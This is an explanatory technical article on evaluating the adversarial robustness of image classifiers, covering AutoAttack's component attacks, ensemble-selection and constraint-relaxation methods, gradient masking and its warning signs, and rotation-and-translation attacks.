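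Corrections of this size changed the ranking of defences. A CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, about 22 points above the 47.04% published for an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 36.45%, about 8 points below the older network's 44.04%. The 49 models were not a random sample, because some authors did not reply or could not supply a model. Some published figures came from only part of the test set.

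### Three models, attack by attack

The table shows each model's accuracy after each attack ran alone on the whole test set. The first model is an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from a software library by Engstrom and colleagues. The second, by Atzmon and colleagues, is a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients vanish. The third is an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. The l_infinity limits are 8/255, 0.031 and 0.3, respectively.

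| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 87.03% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 58.12% | 49.25% | 53.29% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Taghanaki | 98.86% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

On the first model, the four attacks together fool only 7 more of the 10,000 images than targeted APGD-DLR does alone, so nearly all of the four-point drop from the published figure comes from using one better attack. On the second model, an evaluator using only APGD-CE would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 39 points. The third model has no robustness, and any attack in the table alone, except APGD-CE, would have been enough to show this.

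Croce and Hein's main table lists 46 of the 49 models. On each of these, the robust accuracy under the full ensemble is at most 2.17 points lower than under the best single attack. The larger benefit of the ensemble is that the evaluator does not have to know beforehand which attack will be strongest. Targeted APGD-DLR was the strongest on 30 of the 46 models, Square Attack on 9 and FAB on 5, with two ties. Eight of the nine models on which Square Attack was strongest were MNIST models. APGD-CE was never the strongest.

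The next table gives each attack's worst case, which is the model where it fell furthest behind the best single attack.

| Attack | Accuracy it left | Accuracy the best attack left | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 32.34% | 20.44% (Square) | 11.90 points |
| FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square) | 58.84 points |
| Square | 71.43% | 0.53% (targeted APGD-DLR) | 70.90 points |
| APGD-CE | 89.48% | 0.00% (targeted APGD-DLR and FAB) | 89.48 points |

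Attacks fail on different models for different reasons, so a second attack of another kind can succeed where the first fails. The top two rows concern the same network, a k-winners-take-all defence whose output jumps as the image changes. Both attacks in those rows follow gradients of the logits, while the attack that did best on this network uses no gradients. The third row shows the opposite, with random search far behind a gradient attack. Targeted APGD-DLR is the best choice for anyone restricted to one attack, but its 12-point worst case comes from defences that existed in 2020 and could be larger on later ones.

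APGD-CE was the strongest single attack in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on classifiers with a random component. Combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by up to 3.8 points more, a larger drop than combining them produced on any deterministic model in the main table.

### What FAB and Square add on newer models

Melis and colleagues asked whether all four attacks are still worth the computation they require. They tested three adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust models by their AutoAttack scores, and a fourth model that uses the k-winners-take-all defence. They ran the attacks in AutoAttack's usual order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. These are their results for the l_infinity limit of 8/255, with random starts and without gradient averaging. Each column adds one attack to those before it, and the last two columns give the mean number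 of forward and backward passes per image.

| Model | APGD-CE | + targeted APGD-DLR | + FAB | + Square | Passes, first two attacks | Passes, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% fooled | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% fooled | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 1,260 | 5,791 |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.0% fooled | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 1,261 | 5,746 |
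| k-winners-take-all | 65.6% fooled | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 610 | 1,766 |

On the three ordinary models, FAB and Square together found one image in 3,000 that the two APGD attacks had missed. With an l_2 limit of 0.5 they found none, while the mean number of passes rose from 1,388–1,709 to 6,476–8,112. Evaluating the WideResNet on one graphics card took about 9 minutes with the two APGD attacks and 41 minutes with all four.

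On the model with masked gradients, by contrast, Square raised the success rate by 9.6 points, and by up to 10.9 points under other settings. FAB added nothing under any setting, although the ensemble includes it partly for models on which ordinary gradient attacks fail. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the whole ensemble where an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

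Results on a full test set support the finding for ordinary models. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, ran AutoAttack's parts separately on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for two WideResNets, one of which Melis and colleagues also used. APGD-DLR alone reduced accuracy to 67.35% on that network and 67.78% on the other. The full ensemble reduced it to 67.31% and 67.73%, so the other three attacks together fooled the networks on 4 and 5 more images, respectively.

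But four models and one fixed random seed are not enough to determine how often the later attacks matter. Even for a single model, an attack that finds nothing in 1,000 images could have a true contribution of about 0.3 points. The seed matters because a different random start can fool a different image. When Melis and colleagues switched random starts and gradient averaging on or off, the success rate of the two APGD attacks on XCiT-L12 varied between 41.8% and 42.0%, a difference of two images. FAB never added more than one. With a single seed, we can't tell whether FAB found an image that APGD always misses or one that another APGD run would have found.

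The choice of models is a more serious limitation, because all three ordinary models are adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The 2020 results include other models for which the conclusion would have been wrong. On an MNIST model by Jang and colleagues, the three gradient-based attacks, run separately, left accuracy between 93.56% and 94.74%, while Square reduced it to 88.00%. On a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, FAB left 31.19% and targeted APGD-DLR left 33.61%, but the full ensemble left 29.35%. Neither model was completely broken, and an evaluator might well have classed both as ordinary.

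### AutoAE: choosing attacks by gain per step

If the best combination depends on the model, a program could choose the attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, describe such a method, called AutoAE. It starts with no attacks. In each round, it considers every candidate attack $a$ at several numbers of steps $t$, and adds the pair with the highest value of

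$$\frac{Q(A \oplus \langle a, t \rangle) - Q(A)}{t},$$

where $A$ is the ensemble so far, $\oplus$ means adding an attack to it, and $Q$ is the share of a set of training images that at least one of its attacks fools. AutoAE stops when no addition helps or when the next choice would exceed the total step limit.

Suppose attack A fools 30 of 100 images in 50 steps, B fools 32 in 100 steps, and C fools 10 in 50 steps. AutoAE picks A first because A fools the most images per step, 0.6. If B fools only 3 of the images that A missed and C fools 8, AutoAE picks C second, because C adds 0.16 images per step and B adds 0.03. B comes last even though it fools the most images on its own, because A already fools most of them.

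AutoAE's success rate is guaranteed to be at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble of the same candidates could achieve in the same number of steps. This holds because an attack's extra contribution can only shrink as the ensemble grows. The bound is loose, so if the best ensemble fooled half the images, AutoAE would be guaranteed to fool only 31.6% of all the images. The guarantee applies only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build the ensemble.

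Whether a chosen ensemble works on other models therefore has to be tested. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for l_infinity and one for l_2, each using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a single adversarially trained model. They deliberately used older models, which ranked 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards, and limited each ensemble to a total of 1,000 steps, about half as many as AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks can take. Both ensembles included APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at a different class on each restart.

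Liu and colleagues then ran these two ensembles unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models. The ensembles matched or beat existing ones on 44 models and set a new lowest robust accuracy on 29. Most of the gains were small. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models with an l_infinity limit, AutoAE's scores were 0.01 to 0.46 points below AutoAttack's. AutoAE's main benefit is therefore that it produces about the same estimate with less computation.

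Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model, which came from Rebuffi and colleagues. They reported that it reduced the model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for their general ensemble. If so, four familiar gradient-based attacks, with 664 steps in total, fooled the model on about 2,000 more images. But Pan and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with AutoAE's, later listed 66.56% as the best known figure for the same model and obtained 66.51% with their own attack. The 46.3% figure should not count as evidence about that model unless someone reproduces it.

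AutoAE's candidates included APGD, FAB and other gradient-based attacks, but no black-box attacks such as Square Attack, so it could not have chosen the black-box attack needed against the k-winners-take-all model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAE may do badly when the candidates are too similar, or when the model used for construction is too weak to separate good ensembles from bad ones.

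### Constraint relaxation: leaving the permitted set for a while

Pan and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single attack, mainly to save time. They estimated that running AutoAttack on the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench would take one graphics card about 115 hours for one and 177 for the other. Their CR Attack lets the search briefly go beyond epsilon, much as the l_1 version of APGD does at the start.

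The attack first runs PGD and uses the class probabilities to choose a few wrong classes as targets. For each target it takes up to 150 gradient steps, in stages of 30, and halves the step size after each stage. If the permitted change is 8 of the 255 colour steps, the first stage uses a step size of 4. The limit is 12 for the first ten steps and then returns to 8. At one later step in the stage, the attack shrinks the change to within 4, which moves it away from the edge of the permitted set and partly restarts the search. The second stage has a step size of 2, so the three limits are 10, 8 and 6.

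After each step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true limit of 8 and checks whether the classifier gets it wrong. Only a misclassified clipped copy counts as an adversarial example, so the relaxed search doesn't break the threat model. The attack uses up to five restarts, but after the first it continues only with images already close to being misclassified.

Pan and colleagues tested CR Attack on 105 RobustBench models with l_infinity limits. It reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. On a WideResNet by Cui and colleagues, it left 67.55% robust accuracy after 166 passes per image, compared with AutoAttack's 67.73% after 6,666. The speed-up needs an independent check. An image that survives 150 steps towards one target should use at least 150 backward passes, and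 about two thirds of the images survived, so the average should be at least 100, but the reported average is 62. The figures would fit if the attack drops images it seems unlikely to break between stages, but its published pseudocode does not include this.

The 18 images behind that 0.18-point difference show how much one AutoAttack run depends on chance. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on them again with 100 random seeds. It never succeeded on 10 of the images, but it succeeded on each of the other 8 with 5% to 47% of the seeds. More than half of the difference therefore comes from images that AutoAttack seems unable to break at its standard settings, and the rest comes from images it could have broken in another run.

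Relaxation explains only part of the result. With all other settings the same, the attack left the top CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy without relaxation, matching AutoAttack, and 73.59% with it. Across the six models in this comparison, relaxation lowered accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 points. The large saving in computation over AutoAttack must come mostly from the rest of the design, which omits FAB and Square and spends few steps on images that look safe. Like AutoAE, CR Attack relies on gradients, so its results on leaderboard models don't show that it works on models that mask their gradients.

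### Other replacements

Several other papers improve a single gradient-based attack instead of building an ensemble. The Probability Margin Attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a loss based on the difference between two class probabilities. It first optimizes the terms of that difference separately, then optimizes the full difference starting from the first stage's result. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) aims to make PGD faster, which would also speed up ensembles that include it. According to the paper, ordinary PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of RobustBench's robust accuracy on ImageNet with much less computation.

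*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) reported that ensembles with an adjustable limit on passes matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 held-out defences, but RobustBench still used AutoAttack for its rankings. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares forms of adversarial training that need less compute, also keeps AutoAttack as its standard and adds CR Attack as a supplementary measure.

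### When an evaluator can leave out FAB and Square

If the two APGD attacks reduce a model's accuracy to 2%, the evaluator has shown that the model is weak and doesn't need to run FAB or Square. Leaving them out matters when accuracy stays high and someone wants to claim that the model is robust.

A developer can reasonably omit both FAB and Square when comparing many versions of an adversarially trained model under identical settings, provided that the full ensemble has added almost nothing on similar models. Omitting only FAB is also reasonable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does this and uses fewer steps, because FAB posed no threat to its models and computing time was limited. Its accuracies, including those for the baseline models, are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. Its models can still be compared with one another, but not with leaderboard entries. Pan and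 colleagues list four CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack scores between 62.54% and 62.83%, so half a point can move a model several places in the ranking.

Square should stay when a defence adds an unusual layer, loss or processing step that could affect gradients, and when the dataset is MNIST. Leaving it out also removes a reason some evaluators give for trusting their results. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its scores, because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients (Square).

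Waiting for signs of gradient masking before running Square is risky, because the two APGD attacks may not show any. A wide gap between their results is a warning, such as the 38 points on Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. But on Jang and colleagues' MNIST model, robust accuracy was 94.05% under one APGD attack and 93.56% under the other, and Square lowered it by more than five points further. Running Square on 1,000 images drawn at random from the full test set is a safeguard that takes less computation than a full run. If Square fools the model on none of the sampled images that survived APGD, it would probably lower robust accuracy on the full test set by less than about 0.3 points, and the evaluator can report that check alongside the APGD score.

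## Why do gradient-based attacks usually find more small pixel changes than black-box ones?

Each pass through the model gives a gradient-based attack far more information than a black-box attack can get from the outputs alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and one forward pass followed by one backward pass gives the slope of the loss in all of them. A black-box attacker who wants the same slopes must estimate them from the model's outputs, for instance by central differences:

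$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value, and $h$ is a small number. The method takes two forward passes per value, or 6,144 for the whole image. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image, which is too few to estimate even one gradient this way. A 100-step run of APGD takes 200 passes, while the same run with central differences would take more than 614,000.

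Suppose the loss is nearly linear around an image and equally steep in all 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who knows the sign of each slope can move every value by epsilon in the harmful direction, so all the contributions add up. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical total effect is about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times that of a single value. Knowing the signs therefore lets the attacker change the loss about 55 times as much as a typical random step would. The ratio is smaller when some slopes are steeper than others. Square Attack does much better than random guessing because it keeps every change that helps, but each query still tests only one combination of changes.

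Other black-box attacks use fewer queries but estimate the gradient less accurately. Even so, Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries than white-box ones, and that more than 100,000 is not abnormal. White-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations at an l_infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The advantage of using gradients depends on having many values to change. Grid search works better than gradients for a rotation combined with a shift, which has only three values to change.

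### Many peaks of similar height

Accurate gradients would help less if the search often ended at a low local maximum of the loss. This seems to be uncommon. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times per image, the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set. Between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. So there are many separate local maxima, and PGD reaches nearly the same loss at almost any of them. This was true of both normally and adversarially trained networks.

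The experiment doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst case. All the runs used the same method, so they could share a fault. On a network whose gradients are zero everywhere, every run would stay where it started, and the final losses would also cluster. Small differences in loss can matter too, because an image close to the decision boundary may need only slightly more loss to cross it. Extra restarts did lower accuracy on the MNIST network described earlier.

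The experiment also leaves out attacks that use no gradients. On an MNIST model from the same work, Croce and Hein found that APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR each reduced accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%.

### White-box and black-box attacks on the same models

Croce and Hein's results directly compare the attacks on four models by Engstrom and colleagues. Each figure is a model's accuracy under one attack run alone. The ImageNet rows use 1,000 images.

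| Dataset and limit | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 87.03% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 58.12% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.62% | 69.24% | 80.92% |
| ImageNet, l_infinity 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet, l_2 3 | 55.3% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 46.6% |

Targeted APGD-DLR beats Square by 8.8 points in the first row and 11.7 in the second. AutoAttack allows targeted APGD-DLR fewer passes per image than Square, so extra computation cannot explain this. APGD-CE, which has the smallest allowance, also beats Square in every row. The gap grows to 18 or 19 points on ImageNet, where an image of the usual size has about 150,000 values. The counting argument predicts a wider gap, although the ImageNet models also differ from the CIFAR-10 ones in other ways.

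Transfer attacks are another kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. These attacks were less effective than white-box attacks against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Examples from a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and examples from a copy trained only on unchanged images reduced it to 86.0%.

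Targeted APGD-DLR reduced accuracy more than Square did on 36 of the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main table. Nine of the other ten are MNIST models. Square reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than targeted APGD-DLR on eight of these, and both attacks reduced it to 0% on the ninth.

Two features of MNIST may explain the exceptions. Its images have only 784 values, so knowing all the slopes is a smaller advantage. The usual limit of 0.3 is also almost ten times 8/255, and slopes predict the loss less accurately at that distance. Croce and Hein's comparison does not separate these explanations. The tenth model is the k-winners-take-all network, which its designers built to make gradients useless.

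### How a discontinuous model defeats gradients

A gradient describes how the output changes over a very small distance. If the output jumps, the gradient on one side contains no information about the other. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the simple example of an ordinary network with an extra final layer that rounds the logits very finely. The rounding hardly changes the predictions, but it makes the gradients zero or undefined everywhere. An attacker can still estimate slopes by comparing outputs at points far enough apart for the rounded values to differ.

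*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduces sudden jumps in the output of every layer. Most networks pass each layer's outputs through ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and whose result changes gradually as a value passes through zero. The k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) instead keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version with the best reported results, $k$ is a tenth of the number of outputs in the layer.

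Suppose a layer has outputs of 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, keeps the two largest and sets the others to zero. The next layer multiplies the four results by 1, 4, −4 and 1 and adds them, which gives 3.00 + 8.04 = 11.04. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, it replaces the second in the top two, and the sum falls to 3.00 − 8.08 = −5.08. Until that happens, the slope of the sum with respect to the third output is zero because the layer discards that output, so an attacker following the gradient has no reason to raise it.

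Such a switch in an early layer can change which outputs are kept in all the later ones. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost certainly changes which outputs are kept. They also argue that ordinary training still works because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change instead of the image.

The k-WTA defence was designed to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to remove them. Such a defence can raise the accuracy measured under an attack without changing the true robust accuracy. In its original evaluation on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, the lowest accuracy under any attack was 50.7% for an adversarially trained k-WTA network and 43.6% for the same architecture with ReLU.

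On the k-WTA model that Croce and Hein tested, Square left 20.44% accuracy, targeted APGD-DLR 32.34%, APGD-CE 39.99% and FAB 79.28%, the same as the clean accuracy. FAB estimates where the decision boundary lies from gradients at one point, which on this model are valid only very close to that point. APGD starts with large steps whatever the size of the gradient and tests many images along the way, so it probably found some of its adversarial examples by luck. Square compares outputs at images that are far apart relative to the spacing of the jumps in the model's output, and it accepts any change that reduces the margin, whether smoothly or suddenly.

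Tramèr and colleagues diagnosed the problem before designing their attack. They first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then changed the input by up to 0.1% in a random direction and plotted the correct class's lead over the next-best class. The lead stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps to new levels.

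When the local slope is zero, an attack can find a useful direction by measuring the slope over a wider region. Each step of a staircase is flat, but comparing the heights of two points several steps apart shows which way it rises. At each of 100 attack steps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the local slope over 20,000 random changes to the image with a standard deviation of 8/255. This reduced accuracy to 0% for a normally trained k-WTA network and 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The attack required about two million evaluations per image, roughly 200 times AutoAttack's maximum.

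The second result means k-WTA made adversarial training less effective. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds the model's mistakes. If masked gradients weaken that attack during training, the model never learns to resist a stronger attack.

### Obfuscated gradients and smooth replacements

Gradient masking can arise by accident, when training makes a network's gradients point in unhelpful directions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, whether intended or not, and distinguishes three kinds.

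Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the model contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from models with a random component. The gradient from one run may not suit the next, but the attacker can average it over several runs. One such defence, which randomly resized and padded each image, kept 32.8% accuracy in its strongest original evaluation. Averaging over the random transformations reduced this to 0%.

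Vanishing or exploding gradients typically arise when a defence feeds its output back into a network many times before classifying the image. The defence then behaves like an extremely deep network, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows very large. An attacker may be able to bypass the repeated computation by describing the image with other variables.

The paper examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

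For shattered gradients, it introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence applies a step $g$ to the image before passing it to a classifier $f$, and that $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The attacker can then treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

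For example, if $g$ rounds each pixel value to one of eight evenly spaced levels, a value of 0.49 becomes 0.429. The slope of the rounding is zero, so an ordinary gradient-based attack has no gradient to follow. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient at 0.429 and applies it to the original 0.49. If a higher value would increase the loss, repeated steps push the original past 0.50, and the rounded value jumps to 0.571.

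BPDA uses the approximation only in the backward pass. If the attacker also used it in the forward pass, the attack would optimise against a different model, which worked far less well or not at all on the defences in the paper. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' own attack, with pixel changes limited to 0.031. BPDA replaced the sudden change from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp and reduced accuracy to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training without the encoding, had 47% accuracy in the same study.

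Xiao and colleagues expected k-WTA to resist BPDA because approximating every layer would accumulate errors. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a suitable smooth approximation exists, but averaging over a wider region made it unnecessary to find one.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

An evaluator can often detect masking before knowing its cause. The first five signs below come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checks for all seven.

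| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one. | An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably become stuck. |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one. | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. | Random changes should raise the loss much less than changes that follow accurate slopes. |
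| A much larger epsilon does not increase the success rate. | The larger permitted set contains every image in the smaller one. |
| An attack with no limit fails on some images. | The attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class. |
| Doubling the number of iterations increases the success rate. | The original search stopped too early. |
| The loss often moves in the wrong direction during an attack. | Steps along a useful gradient should mostly raise the loss. |

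Poor settings, such as too few steps or steps that are too large, can also cause the last two signs. For random sampling, Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.

In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A transfer attack needs no gradients from the target, so its greater success was evidence that the white-box attack had missed many adversarial examples.

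A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence about whether a defence masks its gradients. Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA with examples made on other networks, found that these did less damage than white-box attacks, and concluded that their defence did not show the usual sign of masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes their test as a weak transfer attack that did not adapt to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues note that even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random weights. By their estimate, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. The k-WTA claim was about 50%. An attack that queried the model directly, such as Square, would have been a better test.

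Square can also miss the problem if the model is random, because a real improvement is hard to distinguish from a lucky output. On one randomised CIFAR-10 defence with 82.39% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein's version of Square reduced accuracy to 78.61%, while APGD-CE reduced it to 48.81%. The white-box attack was much stronger, but this did not show that its gradients were good. Black-box attacks that need the model's scores are also weaker when a defence rounds or hides those scores. Attacks that use only the predicted class avoid that problem but need many more queries.

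If every gradient entry is zero, one-step and iterative attacks fail equally and doubling the iterations changes nothing, so neither check can detect the problem. Increasing epsilon is more informative. At an l_infinity limit of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey, a classifier with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10% robust accuracy, so a higher score proves that the attack is failing. But a low score at such a large limit doesn't show that the attack works well at 8/255.

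A black-box attack can outperform gradient-based attacks even on a model that really is robust. On Zhang and colleagues' MNIST model, the black-box attack Square left 93.97% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack left 94.88%. The gradient-based attack had missed some adversarial examples, but its score was at most 1.56 points too high, because the model's accuracy has a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Such a result is a sign that the gradient-based attack needs improvement, but it doesn't show how far accuracy will fall with a better attack.

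Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that a useless defence could pass every item. If a sign appears, they advise examining the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded and finding out why the white-box attack missed them. The remedy may be a different loss, a smooth replacement for one layer or an adaptive attack designed for that defence.

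## How are rotation and translation attacks run, and why does grid search beat gradients there?

A gradient saves an attacker thousands of queries when there are thousands of pixel values to change. A rotation and shift together have only three settings: the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. Six forward passes are enough to estimate the slope of the loss in all three by central differences, and a few hundred can sample the whole permitted range at regular intervals. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to search this range, and the gradient-based search found the fewest misclassifications.

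### Moving one pixel

The attack turns the image by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shifts it by $\delta u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta v$ vertically. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = \delta u + u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta, \qquad v' = \delta v + u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta.$$

For example, a rotation of 30 degrees takes the pixel at (10, 0) to (8.66, 5), and a horizontal shift of 3 then takes it to (11.66, 5).

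An image has no pixel at 11.66, so the software starts from each pixel of the new image and undoes the shift and the rotation to find the matching point in the original. The new pixel at (12, 5) comes from the point (10.29, −0.17), which lies between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, giving nearer pixels more weight. The weights are 59% for the pixel at (10, 0), 24% for (11, 0), 12% for (10, −1) and 5% for (11, −1). If the matching point lies outside the original image, the new pixel is black.

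Engstrom and colleagues limit rotations to 30 degrees either way and shifts to about 10% of the image size in each direction, so that the result still looks like the original. The shift limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, where their images are 299 pixels wide. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses the same limits in its own spatial attack.

### Three searches

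The gradient-based search starts from a random angle, horizontal shift, and vertical shift, then takes 200 steps of PGD. Interpolated pixel values change continuously with these three settings, so the chain rule can turn the gradient for the pixels into a gradient for the settings. Each step is 1% of a setting's range, so 200 steps are enough to cross the range twice.

The worst-of-k search tries k random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Engstrom and colleagues use k = 10.

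The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 transformations. On CIFAR-10, the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are 2 degrees apart. Grid search and worst-of-k need only the model's outputs, so a black-box attacker can use both.

The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks. It counts each gradient step as one forward and one backward pass.

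| Search | Passes per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 400 | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid | up to 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. The gradient search starts from a random transformation, so the steps added almost nothing. An evaluator who relied on gradients alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by about 60 points.

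Rotation causes most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. Grid search reduced accuracy to 66.17% with translations alone, 24.71% with rotations alone, and 2.80% with both together.

### The odds for random tries

Ten random tries work well because many images have a large share of harmful transformations. If a share $p$ of the permitted transformations fools the model on an image, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds is

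$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 5%, ten tries succeed 40% of the time.

| Share of transformations that fool the model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 775 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (about 1 in 775) | 0.13% | 1.3% | 12% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The share of transformations that cause misclassification varies greatly between images. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, one random transformation leaves 60.93% accuracy. If every image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified, ten tries would leave 0.7%, but they left 20.13%. Some images must therefore have very few harmful transformations. Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares directly on the grid and found that most images are misclassified at only a few grid points, while a sizeable minority are misclassified at 20%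 or more of them.

Worst-of-10 can quickly show that a model is weak, but it is poor evidence that a model is robust. If 1% of the allowed transformations of an image fool the model, an attacker needs 299 random tries for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Why the gradient leads nowhere

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images from each dataset as they varied the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many local maxima with low loss. The MNIST surfaces had fewer, but they had large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. For a single image, the rotation angles that fooled an ImageNet classifier often formed several groups with safe angles between them. Gradient ascent from a random start usually stops at the nearest peak, where the loss may be too low to change the prediction.

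Searches over pixel values also face many local maxima, but those have similar losses. An earlier workshop paper, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017), conjectures that spatial attacks differ because they have so few settings. A point is a local maximum only if the loss falls in every direction. Suppose that at a point where the slope is zero, the loss is equally likely to curve up or down along each axis, independently of the others. One such point in eight would be a maximum with three settings, but only one in $2^{3072}$ with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so a climbing search over pixels would nearly always find a way up. Real loss surfaces don't have independent directions, so these numbers only illustrate the conjecture.

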